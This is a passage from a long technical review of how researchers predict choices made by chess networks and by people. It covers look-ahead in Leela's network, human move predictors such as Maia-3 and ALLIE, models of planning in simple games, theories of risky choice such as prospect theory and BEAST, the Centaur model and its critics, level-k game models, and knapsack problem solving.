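In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network computes this line before choosing the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though nothing moves there until White's next turn. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board. They repeated this for other squares, layers and puzzles.

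Changing the square of White's second move had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Changing the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37 percent.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers found a component that carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero cut the correct move's probability from, say, 50 to 18 percent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads the network's activations, to predict where White's second move would land. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

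This is good evidence that the network sometimes looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues selected positions where it was likely to do so. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. They also studied only the winning line and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would.

Later work addresses part of that gap. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly between positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer Leela network and identified the internal features that most affected each of its two preferred moves. On average, the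 two moves shared only 7 percent of these features, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. None of these studies fully describes how the network chooses. Unlike a searching engine, a network with a fixed number of layers can't calculate for longer when a position requires it.

Even when the network finds the right continuation, it may choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output didn't. The same tests for look-ahead gave similar results in these puzzles and in the ones the network solved. The winning moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves.

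The researchers then adjusted the network's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network recovered the solution in 71.7 percent of the puzzles where it had abandoned it, but failed some puzzles it had previously solved. Leela's full engine also recovered the abandoned solutions when it had enough time to search. Evidence that a network has worked out the engine's move is therefore not enough to predict that the network will choose it.

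## Predicting human players of chess and four-in-a-row

Human chess players consider few of the possible continuations, rely on habit and make mistakes, so knowing the best move only partly helps to predict theirs. Researchers can't run a person's decision process as they can run a chess engine, but Lichess publishes its users' games, which contain billions of human choices. Researchers train networks on these choices and usually judge the networks by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a network's top prediction is the move the player made.

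### Position, rating and the game so far

A beginner and a master often choose differently in the same position, so a predictor needs to know how strong the player is. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes ALLIE, a network trained on 91 million blitz games, which usually give each player three to five minutes in total. ALLIE learns one list of numbers to represent a rating of 500 and another to represent 3000, and it mixes the two for ratings in between, so a player rated 1750 gets an even mixture. From this mixture and the moves so far, ALLIE predicts the next move, much as a language model predicts the next word. It also predicts how long the player will think and who will win.

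Maia began in 2020 as nine networks, each trained on players from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Their only input was the current position. Maia-2 (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. For Maia-3 (2026), Monroe and colleagues reused the design of their network trained on engine moves and added the seven previous positions to the input.

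The test of Maia-3 used 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from Lichess blitz games. It left out each player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and all moves after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

| Predictor | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Searches | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nine networks) | 92 million | No | No | 51.6% |
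| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | No | 53.7% |
| ALLIE | 355 million | Yes | No | 55.7% |
| ALLIE with search | 355 million | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | Yes | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | Yes | No | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | Yes | No | 57.1% |

(GPT-3.5 is a general language model that can continue written records of chess games.)

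The smallest Maia-3 network predicts human moves almost as accurately as ALLIE with about one seventieth of the parameters. Some of this improvement may come from the training data, since Maia-3's games cover 31 months and ALLIE's cover one year. Model size matters less, since making Maia-3 sixteen times larger adds only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found that doubling ALLIE's size had a small effect.

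A strong engine's own moves predict what people will play less well than Maia does, but they are still useful because players of every level see that they should recapture a queen. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a gain of 2.5 percentage points as around half of the difference between Stockfish and the first Maia at matching amateurs' moves, which puts Stockfish about five points behind. This figure is rough, and the difference is probably larger for beginners than for strong amateurs.

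### Whether the predictor should plan

Although people plan when they play, adding planning to ALLIE raised its accuracy at predicting their moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and the benefit appeared among players rated 2300 or higher. Zhang and colleagues added a tree search that uses ALLIE's own predictions to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate them. The search averages 50 simulations per move and runs more in positions where ALLIE predicts that a person will think for longer.

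The search made a much larger difference to how well ALLIE played. Zhang and colleagues had several versions of ALLIE, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. Below a rating of about 2100, ALLIE was roughly as strong as its opponents even without search. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136 without search and 2528 with it. The version without search sometimes loses a piece in a way that strong players wouldn't. These blunders lose games, but they are so rare that the two versions match human moves almost equally often.

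Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, kept the engine separate from the predictor of human moves. The system, MATILDA, takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, scores each with Stockfish, and uses a small additional network to adjust the probabilities based on the scores. On blitz games by players rated 3000 or more, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

To measure how much the engine scores contributed, Carlson trained two otherwise identical versions on less data, one with the scores and one without. The measure of error was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move played. The scores reduced this error by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6 percent for those rated above 3000. The scores helped most when the move Maia-3 rated most probable was a tactical mistake and the player avoided it.

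These figures don't show the rating at which engine scores start to help, because MATILDA had no engine scores for blitz positions below 2800. Undetected cheating could also make engine scores look more useful than they are. Bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules produced 76 to 98 percent of the raw positions in the samples rated 3000 or more. Carlson removed those positions, but other engine users may have escaped detection.

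Carlson's comparison of Go players is cleaner. Engine scores made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs but reduced the error for professionals by about 2 percent. The benefit was similar for games from 2014–15 and 2025. Since the earlier games predate superhuman Go programs, the professionals must have found the high-scoring moves on their own.

Adding search can also make predictions much worse. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous twentieth-century players, and it matched 45.5 percent of their moves on average. With a tree search of 100 simulations per move, it matched only 26.3 percent. ALLIE's search did not cause a drop like this, so the drop probably has more to do with the search settings than with how champions think.

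Yet the search brought the model's overall distribution of moves closer to each player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues measured this by assigning every move to a cell in a 15-by-15 grid, with similar moves close together, and comparing how often the player's and the model's moves fell in each cell. A model can match these totals while choosing the wrong move in every position. The researchers also caution that the search may have improved the measure partly by smoothing the distribution.

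A fixed amount of search is unlikely to suit every position, because people adjust how far they look ahead. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) asked 65 people to trace paths through grids, collecting every gem without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. They compared people's first attempts with those of eight planners that looked from one to eight gems ahead. The planner that fit best was usually the one that looked just far enough to solve the puzzle. ALLIE's results are consistent with this. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed at only 2318 when it ran 50 simulations for every move, about 200 points lower than when its search varied with predicted thinking time.

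Estimates of how far chess players look ahead differ widely. According to Eluchans and colleagues, classical studies put the average for top players between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, but another study found an average of 13.8 for grandmasters.

### Game history, the clock and the individual player

A full description of a chess position contains everything relevant to finding the best move, so a perfect player could ignore how the position arose. But people tend to follow plans over several moves, so their earlier moves help predict the next one. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's accuracy improved substantially when it received the seven previous positions, but that increasing the number to 31 brought no noticeable further improvement.

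Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured the effects of history and time separately, using a network with 15.3 million parameters and 117 million rapid games, which are slower than blitz:

| Input | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position and ratings | 47.6% |
| Position, ratings and the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| All of these, plus the time control and clock | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit of history comes from the last few moves. With only the last five moves, the full version still reached 54.0 percent. The player's actual move was among its top five predictions 91 percent of the time.

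Otter's accuracy isn't comparable with Maia-3's, because the test games are different. The effect of history may also be smaller in a better network. Otter's position-only version scored more than five points below the published figure for Maia-2, which also uses only the position, so a better network might have learned from the position some of what Otter learned from history.

Knowing the individual player improves predictions less. An earlier method needed about 5,000 of a person's games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, to predict that person's moves better than a general Maia network did. Tang and colleagues' method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games.

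1. They adapt Maia-2 to a varied group of players who have played many games, and it learns a list of numbers for each one.
2. A second network examines a new player's games and picks out the most similar players from this group. An average of their lists, weighted by similarity, becomes the new player's starting list.
3. Further training adjusts only this list to fit the new player's moves.

Prediction accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 percent with 20 games per player, and to only 53.7 percent with 500. Yet with 20 games, the second network can identify a player among 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time. A player's style is easy to recognize across hundreds of moves, but knowing it helps little in predicting any single move.

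### A model of how people search

Networks such as Maia-3 predict people's moves without explaining how people choose them. Psychologists have made more progress explaining those choices in simpler games. In four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) describes a model of human play that van Opheusden and colleagues had developed.

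- **Features.** The model evaluates a position by counting patterns that could lead to a win, such as three pieces in a line, and adding up their weights. It also favors squares near the center.
- **Noise.** It adds a random error to each evaluation. Before every move it also ignores some features at random, which represents lapses of attention.
- **Search.** It repeatedly explores the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and discards moves that look poor.
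- **Stopping rule.** A stopping parameter determines how likely the search is to end after each step.

For example, suppose Black is considering two moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines White's replies to the first move and finds one that lowers that move's value to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the model explores it next.

Kuperwajs and colleagues had records of nearly 11 million games people played against a computer opponent in a mobile app. They fitted the model to 90 percent of these games and tested it on about 544,000 others, where it matched 34.9 percent of the people's moves. We can't tell from this figure whether the model is poor or the players are erratic.

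To tell the difference, we need to know the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any predictor could reach given that people choose differently in identical situations. If only half of all players choose the most common move in some position, a predictor that knows only the position can't be right more than half the time. Researchers could calculate the ceiling directly if each position were repeated enough times, but even in this huge data set most positions after the opening occurred only once.

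Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used neural networks to estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy. They trained 25 networks of different sizes to predict the same moves, stopping when larger networks were not significantly more accurate. The largest network correctly predicted 41.7 percent of the moves, so the model was missing about seven percentage points of predictable behavior.

The researchers also used the network to find out what the model was missing. They looked at the positions where the two sets of predictions differed most, and noticed that the model often failed to account for an opponent's immediate threat. It gave defensive moves such low values that it discarded them before exploring them. Adding a weight for such threats closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network, as measured by the log probability of the moves played. Adding a preference for opening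 in a corner also helped slightly, since many people start there even though they have no strategic reason to.

This estimate of the ceiling applies to predictors that use only the current board. The network had no information about who was playing or how the game had gone, and the results from chess suggest that such information would improve predictions.

### Playing a game for the first time

People new to a game may hardly search at all. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed 121 grid games for *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, nearly all of them unfamiliar to the participants. In some, only diagonal lines count, and in others the first player to complete a line loses. The researchers had 302 people play one another in 40 of these games and in tic-tac-toe, and nobody played the same game twice. The players made 9,892 moves in total.

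Collins and colleagues compared these moves with the predictions of a model they call the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. It gives each empty square a score:

V = 2^a + 2^b + 2^(1 − d)

Here a is the length of the longest line the player would form by moving there, counting only lines that could still win. The number b is the length of the line the opponent would form there, minus one half, because people tend to care more about attack than defense. The number d is the distance from the center, scaled between 0 and 1. The model adds 1 to a if the move wins, and it doesn't subtract the half from b if the move blocks a win.

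When a player needs four in a row to win, the main term in a move's score V is 32 for a winning move, 16 for blocking a win, 8 for making three in a row and about 5.7 for stopping the opponent from making three. The model chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^V, so a move that scores two points higher is about seven times as likely.

The main alternative to the Intuitive Gamer was the Expert Gamer, a generalized version of van Opheusden and colleagues' model. The Expert Gamer expands its search tree 636 times per move, the average in their data, and looks about five moves ahead. It also evaluates the whole board, not just the lines around one square. In simulated games, it needed about 500 times as many board evaluations as the Intuitive Gamer.

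The Intuitive Gamer nevertheless predicted people's moves better. On average (a geometric mean), it gave the move a person played about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of a random guess. The Expert Gamer often gave high probability to strong moves that wouldn't occur to a beginner. When its search showed that every move would lose against perfect play, it spread its probability over many moves, though people sometimes strongly favored one.

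Because the two models evaluate the board differently, this comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from searching less. Late in the game, deeper-searching versions predicted people about as well. The Intuitive Gamer was the best model in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a line loses.

Another 314 people watched recordings of these games, which the researchers paused at three points, and marked where they thought the player should move next. The viewers gave the players' actual moves about the same probability as the Intuitive Gamer did. A calculation that looks one move ahead can thus predict a beginner about as well as other people can, although the viewers might have answered differently if asked where the player *would* move.

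Because several viewers judged each board, the researchers could estimate a noise ceiling without training a network. They randomly split each board's viewers into two groups and measured how far apart the groups' predictions were. On most boards, the Intuitive Gamer came close to this ceiling.

### Cheap predictions with limited accuracy

Someone who copied the moves of an exact predictor of a beginner would only play like a beginner, so the copying argument sets a much lower minimum on the computation needed to predict people than on that needed to predict perfect players. The results suggest that useful predictions take little computation. Looking one step ahead is enough to predict much of how people play new games, and a network with 5 million parameters matches more than half of people's moves in blitz chess. Training takes more computation than predicting, and Otter's took 30 days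 on one graphics processor.

But these predictions have limited accuracy. Maia-3 matched 57.1 percent of people's moves, while networks trained on Stockfish's searches matched 69.4 percent of Stockfish's, although the test positions were different. An observer can also rerun Stockfish's search, but a person's choice depends partly on what they noticed and how tired they were, and game records don't contain either. As Tang and colleagues point out, a player won't always choose the same move in the same position. After 20 of a player's games, Maia4All's predictions of their next move were on average as uncertain as a random pick from 4.3 equally likely moves.

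Nobody knows exactly how accurate a predictor of human chess moves could be. Maia-3 gains little from additional parameters, which suggests that it is fairly close to the limit for the inputs it receives. Those inputs don't include the clock, and Otter's results suggest that a predictor that uses the clock could be more accurate.

Blunders are especially hard to predict. Kumar S found that Otter predicts too few of them, because it tends to predict the most common move at each rating and any particular blunder is rare. This may help explain why Otter matched 57.4 percent of moves by players rated 1900 to 1999 but only 49.5 percent by those rated below 1100. Kuperwajs and colleagues also found that their network predicted stronger players better in four-in-a-row. The weakest players can therefore be the hardest to predict exactly, even though matching their strength takes the least computation.

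## Predicting people who choose between gambles, play one-shot games or pack a knapsack

A gamble that pays 4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200. An agent that maximizes expected value will prefer it to a certain 3,000, so one multiplication predicts its choice. People are less predictable. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put this hypothetical choice to 95 people in the 1970s, 80 percent took the certain 3,000.

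People choosing between simple gambles are therefore harder to predict than an optimizer. The copying argument gives no useful lower limit on how hard they are to predict, because copying their choices gives a lower expected payoff than calculating each gamble's expected value and choosing the highest.

### Prospect theory and BEAST

Kahneman and Tversky also offered a second pair of gambles, in which both chances of winning were a quarter of what they had been.

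| Pair | Option | Expected value | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 80% |
| First | 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 3,200 | 20% |
| Second | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 750 | 35% |
| Second | 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 800 | 65% |

Expected utility theory could explain the choices in the first pair, because it allows people to value 4,000 less than four thirds as much as 3,000, but it can't explain the choices in both pairs. If someone values the certain 3,000 at more than 0.8 times the value of 4,000, dividing both sides by four shows that they should also choose the 3,000 in the second pair, yet at least 45 percent of the people switched.

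Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed to explain such results, also transforms the probabilities. In their 1992 version, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a probability p of winning gets the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This formula gives 0.8 a weight of 0.61, 0.25 a weight of 0.29 and 0.2 a weight of 0.26. With payoffs in thousands, the certain 3,000 is worth 2.63 and the gamble only 2.06. In the second pair, the 3,000 option is worth 0.76 and the 4,000 option 0.88. The theory therefore gets both majorities right. (It treats losses separately and gives them more weight than gains of the same size.)

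BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, explains the same choices without transformed probabilities. In this model, a person estimates the difference in expected value between the options, then imagines a few outcomes of each and adds the difference between the two averages, plus random noise. Some of the imagined outcomes follow the true probabilities. Others are biased, because the person may treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only the worst one, or register only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss.

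In the first pair, the gamble's expected value is 200 higher than the certain 3,000. But if 4,000 and 0 seem equally likely, the gamble is worth only 2,000 on average, and its worst outcome is 0, so the biased samples favor the certain 3,000. In the second pair, the worst outcome is 0 for both options, and if all outcomes seem equally likely, the 4,000 option is worth more on average (2,000 versus 1,500). *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) reports that BEAST reproduces 14 well-documented departures from standard theory and has won two international competitions in predicting choices.

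### Formulas and networks trained on choices13k

Researchers can now compare such theories on choices13k, a data set of about 13,000 choice problems that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. Peterson's team trained neural networks on it, each constrained by a different theory. For example, one network could learn any utility function but had to multiply utilities by the stated probabilities. Their most accurate interpretable model, the "mixture of theories", switches between different utility and weighting functions depending on the pair of gambles.

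Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, looked for short formulas instead, using symbolic regression. Their program repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of formulas and keeps those that fit best for their length. A language model suggests improvements and new ideas. They ran the program on 8,931 problems from choices13k, each with about 50 recorded choices.

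| Formula | Problems where it predicted the preferred option | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 50.4% | 0.0488 |
| Difference in expected value | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| Expected utility | 81.3% | 0.0221 |
| Prospect theory | 82.4% | 0.0200 |
| Longest formula found | 81.1% | 0.0190 |

The longest formula has the lowest squared error between the predicted and actual proportions of people choosing an option, although prospect theory more often identifies the option most people preferred. The program arrived at expected utility and prospect theory without being given either formula, but the language model had very likely been trained on text about both.

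*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) predicts the same data with a mixture of twelve simple rules, such as choosing the option with the better most likely payoff or avoiding the larger possible regret. The rules have no adjustable parameters, but the weight on each depends on features of the gambles. The model's squared error is 0.0117, almost as low as the 0.0114 of the mixture of theories, and it transfers much better to a separate data set. About half of the total weight goes to two rules that pick the left or the right option without comparing them. Seror takes this as a sign that many online participants weren't paying attention, which no analysis of the gambles could predict.

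*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror 2026) tests whether individuals rely on a few rules. In a data set with 686 people, 53 percent made choices that fit a small set of rules significantly better than choices simulated with BEAST did. On average, however, the fit exceeded what the method produces mechanically by only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Completeness

An accuracy of 82 percent could mean that prospect theory misses a lot, or that people are too erratic for any theory to do much better. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure called completeness to tell these apart. It is the share of the predictable variation in behavior that a theory captures:

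completeness = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*).

A theory's completeness is (E₀ − E)/(E₀ − E*), where E₀ is the error of a naive baseline, E is the theory's error, and E* is the error at the noise ceiling, which researchers usually estimate with a flexible machine-learning model. Fudenberg and his coauthors found that prospect theory was about 95 percent complete at predicting the sum of money that people considered as good as a given simple gamble. Existing models of how people make up random-looking sequences of coin flips captured only a small fraction of the predictable variation.

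A model's completeness on choices13k is the percentage of the possible reduction in error it achieves, measured from the constant's error down to the lowest achievable error, 0.0114. Expected value is 62 percent complete, expected utility 71 percent, prospect theory 77 percent and Seror's model 99 percent. Seror reports 97 percent because he starts from the error of the expected-utility network instead of a constant. These percentages are rough because they combine results from two papers that may have used slightly different test problems.

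The percentages would also fall if a better predictor appeared. A proportion estimated from 50 independent choices has an expected squared error of up to 0.25/50 = 0.005 from sampling alone. If 0.005 were the true minimum, prospect theory would be about 66 percent complete. The difference between 0.005 and 0.0114 may come from regularities that nobody has found, or from repeated choices by the same people, which are not independent.

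### The same gambles described differently

Predicting an expected-value maximizer requires knowing only the payoffs and probabilities, but predicting a person also requires knowing how the problem was presented. Hong and colleagues asked 2,634 people to choose which of two customers to target with a promotion. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10 to 11 percent or customer B's from 5 to 10 percent. Targeting B is better because it adds 0.05 expected purchases instead of 0.01. Half of the participants also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one and two purchases. This changed many people's choices, even though they could have calculated those probabilities themselves, but it did not improve the choices' expected value.

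Marantz and Plonsky described gambles in words instead of numbers. In one of their examples, the first option pays 1 for certain, and the second pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. The second is obviously better when the numbers are shown. But in the verbal version they praised the first for its consistency and described the second as an option for "risk-takers", which makes choosing the first quite reasonable.

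They tested predictors on 1,000 such verbal problems. GPT-4o, a language model, predicted the majority choice in 87 percent of 100 held-out problems after training on the others. A model that first used a language model to extract BEAST's features from the text had more than three times GPT-4o's squared error. With numerical gambles, however, a machine-learning model built on BEAST's features predicted people better than the trained GPT-4o did. Psychological theory seems to help most when the problem comes in the form the theory was built for.

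### Centaur

Each of these predictors handles one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many at once. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into Psych-101, a text dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened earlier in the participant's session. The training adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 percent of the original ones, and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

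Binz and colleagues report the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice. Their main results are below, converted back into probabilities (as geometric means).

| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
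| New task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialized models in all but one of the experiments compared. The comparison somewhat favors Centaur because Binz and colleagues gave each specialized model a single set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices.

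Centaur can also help researchers find a much smaller model. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. One explanation, generated by a language model, was that people count the good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. Binz and colleagues examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted well and found that people sometimes followed a reliable expert even when the other product had more good ratings. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, counting good ratings and following the most reliable expert. The new formula has two adjustable numbers and fit the choices as well as Centaur did.

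### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Some critics object that predicting behavior isn't the same as modeling thought. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and could learn almost any statistical regularity, including ones no human mind would produce. A theory of memory, for instance, should rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that other language models could fit behavior in one of the standard tasks about as well as Centaur without training on it, when given a description of how the task worked.

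These objections concern Centaur's value as an explanation, not as a predictor. Orr and colleagues also note that the published paper makes weaker claims than the preprint, which called Centaur the first true unified model of cognition. In the published version, Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn the model into a theory of cognition.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could outperform specialized models even without a description of the task, by exploiting patterns in people's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. When they removed everything except the past choices, it still beat the specialized models on two of the four. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to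 always answer "J", Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks, although a model that obeyed the order would have failed. Its predictions were most accurate with the original text. Live Science asked Centaur's creators about these findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication.

Ignoring an order to answer "J" isn't clearly a fault in a predictor, since the people whose choices Centaur was predicting never received that order. The dependence on past choices matters more, because a predictor that relies on them will do worse at the start of a session or with a person it hasn't observed.

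Later tests suggest that the models' predictions depend only partly on people's past choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information across 27 experiments. When they kept the past choices but replaced the problems' content and the feedback with placeholders, the models lost 76 percent of what they had gained from training and predicted worse than chance. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, applied Centaur to nine studies of how programmers read code. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama did and depended less on their earlier answers.

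Tests that remove information are hard to interpret, however, because a model can predict people well from their past choices alone even if they also used other information. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated agents that chose among four options with changing rewards. In one version, the agents' preferences depended only on the rewards they had received. A language model trained on their choices and rewards gave the actual next choice an average probability of 68 percent. One trained on the choices alone still reached 62 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Past choices helped because an agent that keeps returning to an option has probably been doing well with it.

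The difference between predicting the next choice and predicting a whole sequence is more serious. Suppose a person picks one option 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the other option 50 times. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the rule has to produce the whole sequence from its own earlier predictions, it never switches.

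Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They fed its own choices back to it as it played a game in which the better of two options changes halfway through. In some runs it never switched, although it had predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama had. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur this way on three other experiments and found its behavior humanlike. The two groups disagree about one experiment that both tested, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found no increase in its exploration when more choices remained. Centaur is more reliable for an observer who sees each choice before predicting the next than for one who must forecast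 a whole session in advance.

Oh and Gobet matched Centaur's accuracy on new participants in familiar experiments with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size. Making the models larger barely improved this accuracy, which suggests that the predictions are close to the noise ceiling for the experiments in Psych-101. Larger models were still clearly better in experiments unlike those used for training.

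### One-shot games

A gambler only has to consider chance, but a player in a game also has to consider what the other player will do. In a one-shot matrix game, two players who have never met each choose one action at the same time. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 2 | 0, 5 |
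| Bottom | 3, 4 | 4, 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player picks Top with probability 1/4 and the column player picks Left with probability 4/9. Even an observer who knows that both players follow the equilibrium can predict only these probabilities.

Economists developed level-k models in the 1990s to describe what people do instead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Top earns the row player 4 on average against a random opponent and Bottom earns 3.5, so a level-1 row player picks Top. A level-1 column player expects 3 from Left and 4 from Right, so picks Right. A level-2 row player expects Right and picks Bottom.

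An observer who knows a player's level can make these predictions with little computation. Predicting a level-1 player requires averaging each row of the table, and each further level requires one more search for a best response. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a large game is PPAD-complete, so a person who reasons only one or two steps ahead can be much easier to predict than a player who follows an equilibrium. The hard part is finding the person's level, which one choice may not reveal.

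In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang trained a machine-learning algorithm on past experiments and examined the games where it predicted people's choices correctly and the level-1 model didn't. People in these games often avoided the action with the highest average payoff when another action was almost as good and less risky. Adding one parameter for risk aversion made the level-1 model more accurate.

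Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues collected a much larger data set in 2025, with over 90,000 decisions in about 2,400 games. A neural network trained on it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. Oh and Gobet note that people's strategic sophistication in these results varied between games more than a theory with fixed parameters allows. Using an interpretable version of the network, Zhu and colleagues found that in more complex games, people reason less well about their opponents and respond less accurately to what they expect them to do. An observer therefore can't measure someone's strategic sophistication in one game and assume it will be the same in the next.

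A predictor trained on people may also predict other agents poorly. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on four economic games, it correctly predicted 64 percent of human responses but only 35 percent of the responses of an artificial agent with matched statistics. People who attempted the same predictions also did worse with the artificial agent.

### People packing a knapsack

Unlike a choice between two gambles, the knapsack problem is hard for both people and computers to solve. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts asked volunteers to solve knapsack problems on a computer and compared their success with the difficulty of each problem.

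Their measure of difficulty comes from an algorithm by the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni. The algorithm puts each set of k items in the bag in turn and fills the remaining space with the items that have the most value per unit of weight. The difficulty of a problem is the smallest k for which this produces the best packing. In the earlier example with a capacity of 10, filling the bag by value per unit of weight alone gives A and D, which is not the best packing, so the difficulty is above 0. The difficulty is 1 because, if the algorithm starts with B, A no longer fits and it adds C, which gives the best packing.

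People found the best packing less often as k increased. Only a minority found it at all, and those who did often found it quickly but seemed not to realize they had. The volunteers also kept working well past the point where more effort was worthwhile. Yet their packings came closer to the best possible value on harder problems.

Knowing the best packing helps to predict a person's choices mainly on easy problems. When k is zero, a perfect packer and one who sorts by value per unit of weight choose the same items, apart from ties, and many people will too. On a hard problem, most people won't choose the best packing, so knowing it does little to identify what they will choose. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people's attempts resembled computer algorithms in some respects but differed greatly from one person to another, and that limited memory affected their search. To predict which items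 someone will choose, an observer would have to follow that person's search, including where it starts and when it stops.

Predicting whether a person will succeed is easier. Calculating k requires knowing the best packing, but Juan Pablo Franco, Nitin Yadav, Bossaerts and Murawski later used a measure of difficulty that can be calculated without it. They asked people whether any packing could reach a target value without exceeding the weight limit. In the example, a target of 20 is easy because A alone is worth 30, and a target of 70 is easy because all four items together are worth only 74 and weigh far too much. The hard targets lie in between. For random problems, researchers can find this hard region using two ratios, the capacity divided by the total weight and the target divided by the total value.

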